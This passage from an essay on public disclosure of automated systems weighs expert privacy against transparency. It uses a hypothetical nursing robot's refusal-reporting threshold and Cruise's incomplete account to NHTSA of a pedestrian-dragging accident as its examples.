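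Scrutiny could also change the decision. The company might lower the limit to 0.5% because nobody wants to defend the higher risk in public. The robot would then report more refusals. If the nurse is right, more patients would hide their refusals, and the lower limit would make them less safe.

The robot's log wouldn't reveal either problem. It contains the limit, but not the team's reasons for choosing it.

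One way to reduce the pressure is to let other experts examine the reasons in private and publish only their verdict. A panel of nurses could hear the real argument for the 1% limit and ask for evidence that patients hide refusals. But the public then has to trust the panel, which may share the blind spots or interests of the people it examines.

Another reply is that a society can demand prompt and complete disclosure of what a robot did and still give experts some privacy when they discuss why they designed it that way. Nguyen's worry concerns judgments that outsiders may find hard to understand, such as the nurse's. Anyone can understand that a car dragged a woman for 20 feet, and Cruise could have disclosed this without putting any subtle professional reason at risk.

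The distinction won't settle every case, because public pressure can distort accounts of plain facts as well as expert judgment. Cruise's concern about media coverage of the accident helped to distort what it told people about the facts. But less disclosure would hardly have helped. NHTSA's remedy was to require the company to describe its own car's part in an incident, regardless of how the media covered the other driver.
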